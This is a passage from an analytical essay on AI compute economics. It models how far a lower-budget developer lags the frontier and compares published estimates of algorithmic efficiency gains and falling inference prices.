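The first row puts Amodei's conclusion in numbers. If T = 0, the share is 1 whatever the value of *a*, so matching the leader today takes as much compute as the leader uses. A follower who can accept being three months late needs much less, about half the leader's compute at a = 3 and a third at a = 20. Three months probably makes no difference to a hospital choosing software, so it would be reasonable to say that efficiency gains have made something close to the frontier cheap. But a company competing to sell the best coding tool may lose customers to a rival if it is three months behind.

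We can also turn the formula around. If a follower has 1/r of the leader's compute, its lag in years is

lag = ln r / ln(a × k)

With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower is about 10 months behind at *a* = 3, 7 months at *a* = 10 and 6 months at *a* = 20. Faster efficiency growth shortens the lag because both developers improve more quickly, so the follower takes less time to cover the same difference in capability. On Amodei's made-up scaling curve, a developer with a tenth of the compute scores 20 points below the leader at any value of *a*. The measured lag could therefore shrink from 10 months to 6 without the follower narrowing the capability gap or needing less compute to match the leader.

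The lag depends on *k* just as much as on *a*, and fivefold growth describes the largest models, which were often not the best ones. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or growth of less than 1.6-fold a year. With *k* = 1.55 and *a* = 3, a developer with a tenth of the compute would be about 18 months behind instead of 10. The follower would be no weaker relative to the leader, but it would take longer to reach the leader's current level because both developers would be improving more slowly.

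The model so far assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If the follower's budget is fixed instead, *r* grows as fast as the leader's training cost, which has been rising by a factor of about 3.5 a year. At a = 3, the lag then gets about five and a half months longer every year.

Progress is also less smooth in practice than in these formulas. Pilz and colleagues point out in a footnote that algorithmic gains arrive as separate innovations, and developers also release models in steps. Suppose the leader trains one model a year and a follower with a tenth of the compute can train whenever it likes. With a lag of 10 months, the follower can match or beat the leader's latest model for roughly the last two months of each year, until the leader's next model overtakes it. With a lag of 6 months, the follower can do so for half the year. Faster efficiency growth can therefore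 let small developers reach the frontier more often if leaders train new models rarely.

### What secrecy does to the cost

If new methods reach the follower only after *d* years, the follower is working with an efficiency that is lower by a factor of a^d. The share of the leader's compute it needs becomes

share = k^(−T) × a^(−(T − d))

At a = 3, if the leader keeps a secret for half a year, a follower needs about 1.7 times the leader's compute to match it today. The next table shows the effect at the same three rates of efficiency growth, again with k = 5 and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

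| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag with shared methods | Lag with half a year's secrecy | Compute needed to match the leader today |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | 10 months | 13 months | 1.7 times the leader's |
| a = 10 | 7 months | 11 months | 3.2 times the leader's |
| a = 20 | 6 months | 10 months | 4.5 times the leader's |

When everyone shares methods, efficiency growth has no effect on the compute needed to match the leader. When the leader keeps its methods secret, faster growth raises the compute needed to match it, because missing the last half-year of methods is a bigger handicap when methods improve quickly. The compute a follower needs for older abilities could then fall faster than ever, while the compute needed to match the frontier rises beyond its budget.

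This version overstates the penalty for followers who do good research of their own, because it assumes that they find nothing during the half year. A follower who independently discovers half of the leader's secret improvements will have a smaller penalty. The calculation also treats every improvement as equally useful to large and small developers, which may not be true.

### How a cheap entrant could draw level

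The simple version of the model assumes smooth progress and shared methods, and in it a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute never equals the leader. When such a developer seems to catch up, one of the assumptions must have failed. It matters which one, because some failures last much longer than others.

The entrant may have methods that the leader lacks. These need a combined multiplier of 10 to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. One very large discovery of the kind that Amodei says companies make every once in a while would be enough, as would four improvements with multipliers of 2 or thirteen with multipliers of 1.2. But the entrant must also make up for any gains from the leader's own secret discoveries, and the leader can run more experiments. The entrant's advantage lasts only until the leader finds or copies its methods, which will happen sooner if the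 entrant publishes them. The leader can then apply them to ten times as much compute, and the original gap returns.

A new kind of training can have a similar effect even if everyone knows about it. Amodei thought DeepSeek's R1 was probably very cheap to produce once DeepSeek had V3, because R1 added a stage of reinforcement learning on which no company had yet spent much. If every developer is spending $1 million on the stage that matters, it makes little difference that one of them could spend $1 billion. Several companies could therefore make good reasoning models in early 2025 if they already had a strong pretrained model. Amodei expected this to end rapidly once developers spent more on the new stage, as xAI soon did. Another new kind of training could create the same opening, but it would close once the leaders learned to spend large sums on it. GPT-5 showed that this can take a while.

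Copying works differently, and a distinction from Tucker and colleagues helps to explain why. An improvement in data efficiency can multiply the value of everyone's data, or it can act as if everyone had received the same extra amount of data. Transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned from one dataset on another problem, may work in the second way. Suppose the leader has 100 units of effective compute and the follower has 10. If an improvement doubles both, the leader still has ten times as much. If it adds 90 units to both, they have 190 and 100, and the leader has less than twice as much.

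Published model weights are closer to the second case, because they help a small developer far more than a leader who already has something as good. Distillation from a leader's model also lets a follower skip much of the work, and a thief who takes the weights has the same model as the leader on the day of the theft. But none of these followers gets the leader's next model this way, so they have to copy again each time the frontier moves. Copying can keep followers close for years if leaders continue to publish their models or sell access that others can use for distillation, but it can also end quickly if leaders stop doing so.

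A nearly saturated test can make two unequal models look the same. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer whose training budget stays constant with a leader whose budget grows exponentially. They prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, the gap between the two eventually closes. On many measures without a limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap never closes. (This is a result about the long run. On a test scored from 0 to 100, the gap normally widens before it narrows.)

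Two models can be close on one measure and far apart on another. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can train a model that makes about 1.4 times as many errors as the leader's. The follower's model would score about 86 percent when the leader's scores 90, and about 98.6 percent when the leader's scores 99, a gap too small to detect reliably on a test with a few hundred questions.

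But suppose a customer wants a system to carry out one task after another without a mistake. Tucker and colleagues calculate that a system with 99 percent reliability completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, and one with 99.9 percent reliability completes 999. When the leader averages 99 tasks, the follower averages about 69. When the leader reaches 999, the follower reaches about 700. Their test scores are then almost identical, but the gap between them in tasks completed before an error has grown tenfold, from about 30 to about 300.

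Two models that tie on a saturated test will stay tied, because neither can score much higher. The cheap model has caught up for people who need only the ability that the test measures, but a harder test will show the gap again, and that gap matters to people who want to use AI for harder work.

Finally, Pilz and colleagues mention that the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of new capabilities. In the simple version with shared methods, a follower that is 10 months behind would catch up 10 months after the leader stopped training new models. This assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate after the leader stops, which is doubtful if the follower has been getting many of its methods from the leader.

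*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) splits the follower's progress into its own research and what it learns from the leader. In the paper's main example, the follower closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. This helps a lot at first but fades as the gap narrows, because there is less left to learn. In this example, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. If the leader only slows down, the follower never overtakes it as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. That research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability level and date.

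These numbers are not evidence about real companies or countries. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used them to calculate how much the follower must be learning from the leader. If the real catch-up time were shorter, his method would imply that the follower is more independent and the leader has less room to slow down.

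The example still shows what can happen after a pause. In one case, the leader stops for 36 months while the follower continues at full speed and overtakes it. Less than four months after restarting, the leader still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It has far more computing power than when it stopped, and the follower no longer has anyone ahead to learn from. A leader that pauses can therefore lose its lead and regain it, provided it keeps its chips and eventually restarts.

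## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

How far a follower with a small budget trails the leader depends partly on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Published estimates of that rate range from less than 2x to about 60x a year. They differ partly because data are scarce, but also because researchers have measured different things and called them all algorithmic progress.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

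In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability already reached. Frontier progress is the yearly gain in the best attainable capability that comes from better methods, assuming some rate of compute growth.

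We can measure catch-up progress from each model's release date, test scores and estimated training compute. If one developer reaches a certain level with 10²⁵ FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 10²⁴, the compute needed has fallen tenfold.

To know how much of a new frontier model's advantage comes from better methods, we would have to know how well a model trained with the old methods and the same compute would perform. Usually nobody has trained such a model, so researchers train several smaller ones with the old methods and use scaling laws to extrapolate to the larger size.

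Either the catch-up rate or the frontier rate could be faster. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, may have heard how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs, all of which speed up catch-up. But extra compute may yield less and less at the frontier. The old methods would then need enormously more compute to match a new model, so better methods would be equivalent to multiplying compute many times over.

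Even a comparison between two fixed years is similarly ambiguous. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) contrasts the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 result with the compute that 2024 methods save in matching a 2020 result. The two numbers are equal if better methods cut the compute needed by the same factor at every size. If the performance of the 2020 methods levels off as compute grows, they might never match the 2024 result, while the saving on the 2020 result could still be modest.

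### The older estimates

In a 2020 paper, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured catch-up progress directly. They found that matching AlexNet, the image classifier that set the standard in 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute required fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the older estimate that Amodei cites in his essay on DeepSeek.

Language models were harder to measure because few of them had taken the same test over a long period. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted an equation to models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a standard scaling law for a model's error in predicting text:

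error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The researchers then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially over time. Suppose better methods let a model reach the same error with half the parameters and two thirds of the text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by text, so it would fall to a third of its previous level.

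They also found that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell to about a third in an average year, or halved every eight months. But the rate is very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the 95 percent interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from a 1.5-fold to a 64-fold reduction a year. The estimate also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

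A test that can distinguish the models of 2020 is usually too easy for those of 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, where each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it, and scores should rise with capability along an S-shaped curve. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they took. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year.

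The next step is to separate methods from compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this model, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had usable data on three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Using that value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

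By the same calculation, better methods and data would have raised the best models by about 0.3 a year if compute had stayed constant, slightly more than half of the 0.55 they actually gained. Fivefold growth in compute would add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, about enough to explain the rest. This agreement depends on the assumption that k never changes, so that better methods help equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test that assumption.

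The value of k is also uncertain. If it is 0.20, as in the Llama 2 family, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of only 4 a year. If it is 0.12, as in Llama 3.1, compute explains less of the improvement and the estimate rises to a factor of 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50.

They also tried other estimation methods on their data. Estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7 times a year at the capability frontier, though they expect this to be too low because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. A simple regression gave 20 times. Looking for later models that reached the same capability with less compute gave a median of about 10 times, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400. So an analyst could get almost any answer between 3 and 20 from the same models, depending on which reasonable estimation method they chose.

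### Scher's direct measurement

Ho and colleagues put the direct comparison in an appendix because they thought it unreliable. Scher thinks it deserves more trust than their main method, which depends heavily on twelve Llama models. His version works as follows:

1. He takes estimates of training compute from Epoch AI's database and leaves out the least certain ones. For capability, he uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks at the time.
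2. He picks a threshold, such as 20 points, and finds the first model in the data to reach it.
3. He goes forward in time and keeps only the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any before them.
4. He plots the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall.
5. He repeats this at every fifth point on the index and combines the slopes.

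At 20 points, for example, the series starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. Of the 51 models that reached this level, eight successively held the record for lowest compute, and the fitted line falls by a factor of 8.6 a year. Across all the thresholds, the median is a factor of 16 a year. Scher also took a weighted mean of the logarithmic slopes, using weights he chose himself, and got a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60.

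The weighted mean depends heavily on one threshold, 45 points, where the compute needed appears to fall about 30,000-fold a year. Without that threshold, the weighted mean would fall from 57 to about 25, while the median would hardly change. The 45-point series starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute. As Scher says, methods did not improve tenfold in a week. The series also covers only seven months, so the fitted line turns a few differences between companies into a huge yearly rate.

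In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a month of progress would imply that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year.

Scher checked his result against two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³ and performed better. The pair fits his higher figure, a 60-fold fall per year in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, it should have taken 7.1 months before a model trained with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP could match Qwen2.5-72B.

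However, part of that saving only shifted cost from training to use, because the newer model reasons at length before it answers. Scher estimates that running it through the index cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. Reasoning does not explain the whole saving, though, since the two models were also close in ability before they were trained to follow instructions or to reason.

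### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the paper by Ho and colleagues, challenged Scher's method in a public exchange. He suspected that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Their developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes these models easy to match with less compute. Shah did not deny that this happens, but he thought it should be a separate finding about catching up with xAI or Meta, because catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may be much harder.

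When Scher repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but he still thought the drop in the mean was large for removing two data points, and that Grok 3 alone probably accounted for it.

Shah was more worried by how much the slopes varied, which he took to mean that the method was too sensitive to choices that should not matter. When Scher used only the compute estimates Epoch AI was most confident in, the slopes ranged from 1.15 to about 19,400 times a year. When he included less certain estimates, such as the one for Grok 4, one slope was above 10¹⁶. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular number from the method, but noted that even the lower results were mostly above the threefold rate he had previously believed. Overall, he estimated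 a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

Shah also expected the method to overstate catch-up progress because developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks in the index, and test questions are more likely to have leaked into those models' training data. Scher accepted both points. They disagreed more about reasoning models, which do better partly because they use more compute after training. Scher argued that the running cost matters little if the concern is catastrophic misuse. For instance, one group of researchers spent only about $24 for each successful software exploit. Shah replied that the cost does matter for commercially useful tasks at the limit of what models can do.

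Scher's treatment seems reasonable to me for the question of who can afford to train a model, because a developer with a small training budget still gets a capable model, even if it is expensive to run. But it doesn't show that the total cost of having the capability, including the cost of running the model, fell by the same factor as the training cost.

Their forecasts turned out to be close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by the same date in 2026 the cheapest model to reach 65 would have taken about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³, a reduction of nearly 13 times, with an 80 percent interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. (He still expected the result to overstate what he means by catch-up progress.)

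The date has passed, but today's index can't be used to check whether the forecasts were right. Artificial Analysis has revised it, so a score of 65 no longer represents the same ability. A fair test would require running cheap 2026 models on the ten benchmarks in the 2025 version and estimating how much compute their developers used. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### When some developers have better methods

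*Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all developers are equally efficient in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can distort the result if some differences in the quality of developers' methods are not recorded in the data and affect how much compute developers use.

As a hypothetical example, suppose ten times as much compute adds 20 points to a test score, as on Amodei's illustrative curve. Over a year, the leader's compute grows tenfold and its score rises by 30 points. Compute explains 20 of those points, and better methods explain the other 10, the same gain as multiplying compute by about 3.2.

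The researcher doesn't know that ten times the compute adds 20 points and has to estimate this by comparing large and small models from the same year. If the developers with ten times the compute also have methods that are twice as efficient, their models score 26 points higher. The researcher then attributes 26 of the leader's 30 points to compute and concludes that methods became only 1.4 times as efficient. If the developers with more compute have methods that are half as efficient, their models score only 14 points higher, and the researcher concludes that methods became about 14 times as efficient, even though the true rate of improvement is the same in both cases.

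Both patterns are plausible. A company with excellent researchers may attract the most investment, or a company with weaker methods may try to compensate with more chips, as Shah suspected of xAI and Meta. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, calls the problem "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and writes that correcting for it might make growth as much as nine times slower than he had estimated. If this refers to the exponential rate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13 percent a year.

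Ho's best guess in that essay is nonetheless higher than his original estimate. Including all stages of training, he thinks the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He gives weight to individual cases and to several different approaches that suggest rapid progress. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this he calculates that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year. Whitfill's objection applies less to this case because one company trained both models, but the result fits a 3-fold annual improvement better than a 10-fold one.

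| Estimate | What it covers | How it was made | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Compute needed to match AlexNet | About 1.7 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with efficiency growing over time | About 3 times (1.5–64) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, up to 2025 | Common capability scale, with k from Llama models | About 6 times (1–50) |
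| MIRI (Scher) | Mostly pretraining, 2023–2025 | Lowest compute at each index threshold | Median 16 times, weighted mean about 60 |
| MIRI (Scher) | The year after December 2025 | Overall judgment | About 20 times (2–200) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | All stages of training | Overall judgment | About 10 times (2–50) |

The ranges in the table differ in kind. The range for *Algorithmic progress in language models* is a 95 percent interval, the range for Ho and colleagues combines results from three model families, and the ranges for the two judgments are 80 percent intervals.

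*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) is more skeptical, though its author admits to having no experience training language models. It estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself, excluding the switch to the Transformer design that nearly all language models now use, have added up to perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. It attributes most other gains to better data or to adapting software to particular chips.

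The skeptic also suspects Amodei of counting some gains twice in his guess of a 4-fold gain a year. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and can use only 40 percent because a larger number is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60 percent, the company may record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. An outsider sees more compute and unchanged efficiency, so multiplying the company's figure by its growth in compute would exaggerate its progress.

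Karpathy's 600-fold saving on GPT-2 over seven years works out to 2.5 times a year. The skeptic attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100, from better methods and data, works out to 1.9 times a year, far below Scher's rates. But GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, and the cost of reaching a low capability may fall more slowly than the cost of reaching one that was recently at the frontier.

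I would not put much weight on the differences between estimates of 6, 10 and 16 times a year. The evidence is good enough to say that the compute needed for a recent capability has been falling several-fold a year, but too weak to rule out a rate of 3 or 30 times a year.

### The price of using a model

Prices are easier to observe than training compute because companies publish what they charge to run their models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, which gave them the cost of the whole benchmark. Price per token isn't enough for this comparison, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but use so many tokens that each answer is expensive.

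They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing software, the central estimate was a factor of 4.7 a year, but with only 13 data points they could not rule out that costs had stayed flat or risen.

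Some of the fall in price could reflect thinner profit margins. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, where competition between the companies running them keeps prices near the cost of the hardware. The cost of using these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both the science and the mathematics tests. Adjusting for cheaper chips leaves a factor of about 3.2 a year for better methods.

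That figure is close to the old estimate of 3 for training, but the agreement means little because running a model and training one are different tasks, and developers can use distillation to make a small model that is cheap to run. The figure also comes from only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, with the same adjustment for chips, the cost of a given score on the science test did not clearly fall.

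Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The exact rates are uncertain because the samples contain only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. This rise is compatible with the falling cost of a fixed score because the record score keeps increasing. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computation for answering questions falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

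On the science test, scores among the best-value models improved only about half as fast once cost was held constant, so about half of the progress came from spending more. The effect was smaller on the other two tests. These results fit Amodei's account of training, but they concern what customers pay, so they don't prove that training costs moved in the same way.

The price also fell unevenly, by a factor of about 31 a year for the highest range of scores on the science test and 1.7 a year for the lowest. The lower rate fits the slow decline at GPT-2's level, and the difference suggests that a single yearly figure for all capabilities may be misleading.

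*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. It builds a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers, which estimates how the price of a given quality changes across all the models on sale. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year, or a factor of 1.7, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent.

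Part of the gap arises because Zhu averages over the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues look at the best-value models. But even when he tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, prices fell just 37 percent a year at one level and 57 percent at a higher one. The period he studied may explain some of this. The whole decline in his main index happened in 2025, mostly in the months when new models such as DeepSeek's R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the market. The index showed no clear change in the first seven months of 2026.

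Price per token is also an incomplete measure if newer models use more tokens. Zhu tried to estimate the price of a completed task, but he had only one measurement of token use per model, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. None of his results showed whether the price per task had risen or fallen, and he withdrew the decline he had reported in an earlier version of the paper. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, whose work he cites, estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data include too few of the cheapest models to test that estimate.

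His most important warning concerns the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that link his scale across time showed signs of their questions having leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the distances between them. Under one of his statistical treatments, the estimated fall in price dropped from 59 percent a year to 32 percent. The estimate of 6 times a year by Ho and colleagues also depends on the distances between models, so it could be badly wrong even if their scale ranks every model correctly.

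## Whether efficiency gains favour developers with more compute

Amodei's second premise is that an innovation makes every level of capability cheaper by the same factor. His third is that every leading developer finds the innovation or adopts it. Both could be wrong in ways that put developers with little compute at a disadvantage. An innovation may improve large training runs more than small ones, and the company that discovers it may keep it secret.

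### Parallel and diverging curves

A scale-invariant improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. On a graph of capability against compute, it shifts the whole curve without changing its slope. A scale-dependent improvement makes the curve steeper, so the gap between the old and new curves widens as compute grows.

The table below applies a parallel shift and a diverging shift to Amodei's made-up scaling curve. The parallel shift has a multiplier of 4 at every budget. The diverging shift has a multiplier of 1 at $1 million, 2 at $10 million and 4 at $100 million.

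| Training budget | Score with the old method | Score after a parallel shift | Score after a diverging shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| $10M | 40% | 52% | 46% |
| $100M | 60% | 72% | 72% |

A developer with $100 million reaches 72 percent whether the curves are parallel or diverge. A rival with $10 million ends up 20 points behind if they are parallel and 26 points behind if they diverge. Divergence also means that old abilities come within the rival's budget more slowly, because the cost of reaching 60 percent falls to about $35 million instead of $25 million. But if everyone has the new method, matching the leader costs $100 million in both cases. Scale dependence therefore doesn't change Amodei's conclusion about the cost of the frontier, but it makes trailing the frontier more expensive than he assumed.

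### Where the efficiency of language models came from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* implied that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which innovations were responsible.

They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model and measure the effect. They started from a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced its components one at a time with older ones, and recorded how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Normalization keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range, and moving it earlier in each layer gave the largest gain, a multiplier of 1.87. A newer optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, gave 1.67. A newer way of marking word positions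 gave 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17.

Multiplying these gains by the gain from switching from the LSTM, a common language-model design before the Transformer, gives 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes. A company that tests its improvements separately and multiplies the results may overestimate its progress for the same reason.

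Even with rough estimates from other research added for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts, the explained multiplier for such small models was only about 76, far short of the 22,000.

Next they trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable part of the error by about 19 percent for the Transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at one level of error to 29 at a lower one. They extrapolated that it was about 77 for the training runs of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer. They also trained a "retro" Transformer with four components returned to their early forms. Its error fell almost as fast with added compute as the modern version's, so the later changes to those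 components appear to help about equally at any scale.

A second scale-dependent improvement was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, Amodei among them, advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way.

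Gundlach and colleagues did not test this change with new training runs. They took the Chinchilla formula as correct and calculated how much compute the older rule would waste. Their equation gives a multiplier of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. A developer with a tiny budget would have gained almost nothing from the correction. (The calculation also assumes that developers really followed the 2020 rule, which is unclear for many models.)

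For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues used a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the trend among notable models but is roughly a thousandth of what GPT-4 took. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with early Transformers gives an extrapolated efficiency gain of 352 times, and rebalancing model size and training data gives 3.7 times. All the scale-invariant improvements together contribute a factor of about 2.6, for a total of 3,360. Because these gains multiply, the researchers divide up the credit using logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent.

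Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the older estimate. The difference could come from better data or tokenization, many small innovations they did not test, or an error in the extrapolation.

Researchers infer that large developers have gained more from better algorithms than small ones have. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, new algorithms raised efficiency by a factor of perhaps 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to a decade of hardware progress.

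The contrast between 20 and 3,360 is a poor guide to competition between companies, though. One modern chip can do 10¹⁶ operations in under a minute, and nobody is trying to sell a language model trained with so little compute. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a scale at which both the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule are extremely valuable. On the fitted slopes, a developer with ten times a rival's compute gets a Transformer multiplier roughly 2.4 times as large. The rival's disadvantage would matter if the leader were far ahead in compute, but it is much smaller than the contrast implies.

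### Why the measured rate depends on the starting point

If improvements are scale-dependent, we can measure rapid algorithmic progress even in years when nobody invents anything. Suppose a developer discovers the diverging method in the table and then raises its budget from $1 million to $10 million to $100 million in successive years. Its multiplier over the old method goes from 1 to 2 to 4, so its algorithms appear to become twice as efficient each year, but its multiplier over a rival that uses the new method stays at 1.

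Gundlach and colleagues get the same result when they project a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with exponentially growing compute. The models become 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but show no progress relative to ordinary Transformers because their advantage stays constant at twofold. Both results are correct, but the comparison with ordinary Transformers is more relevant to a follower today, since it would never consider training an LSTM.

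This complicates the lag formula in the leader-follower model, which treats efficiency growth and compute growth as separate. If part of the measured efficiency gain comes from larger training runs, efficiency will grow more slowly when those runs stop growing. With compute held constant, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 25 months behind if efficiency tripled every year, and about 40 months behind if it only doubled. Flat spending by the leaders may therefore do less to help followers catch up than the earlier estimates suggest.

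### How far to trust the extrapolation

The scaling experiments ran for about three days on eight older Nvidia chips. To estimate gains in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues had to extend the fitted curves by about five orders of magnitude, so small changes in the slopes greatly affect the result. When they made the gap between the two slopes 25 percent wider or narrower, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the slope and left the rest of the equation alone, it ranged from 17 to about 2 million. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress, so that finding is more robust than the figure of 3,360.

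The LSTM may also have been at an unfair disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both, but they admit that a more extensive search might find settings that make larger LSTMs perform better.

They ran no experiments on data, and their study only covers innovations through 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho thinks that data and scale dependence both matter. He points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than algorithmic changes that need larger runs.

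The study may understate scale dependence. It treats mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one finding a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

The gains from reinforcement learning may also depend on scale. If a model is too weak to solve any of the training problems, it produces no correct answers to reinforce. Forethought also cites reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But nobody has measured how the compute multiplier of reinforcement learning changes with scale. A clean experiment would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes after several other training stages that also affect the result.

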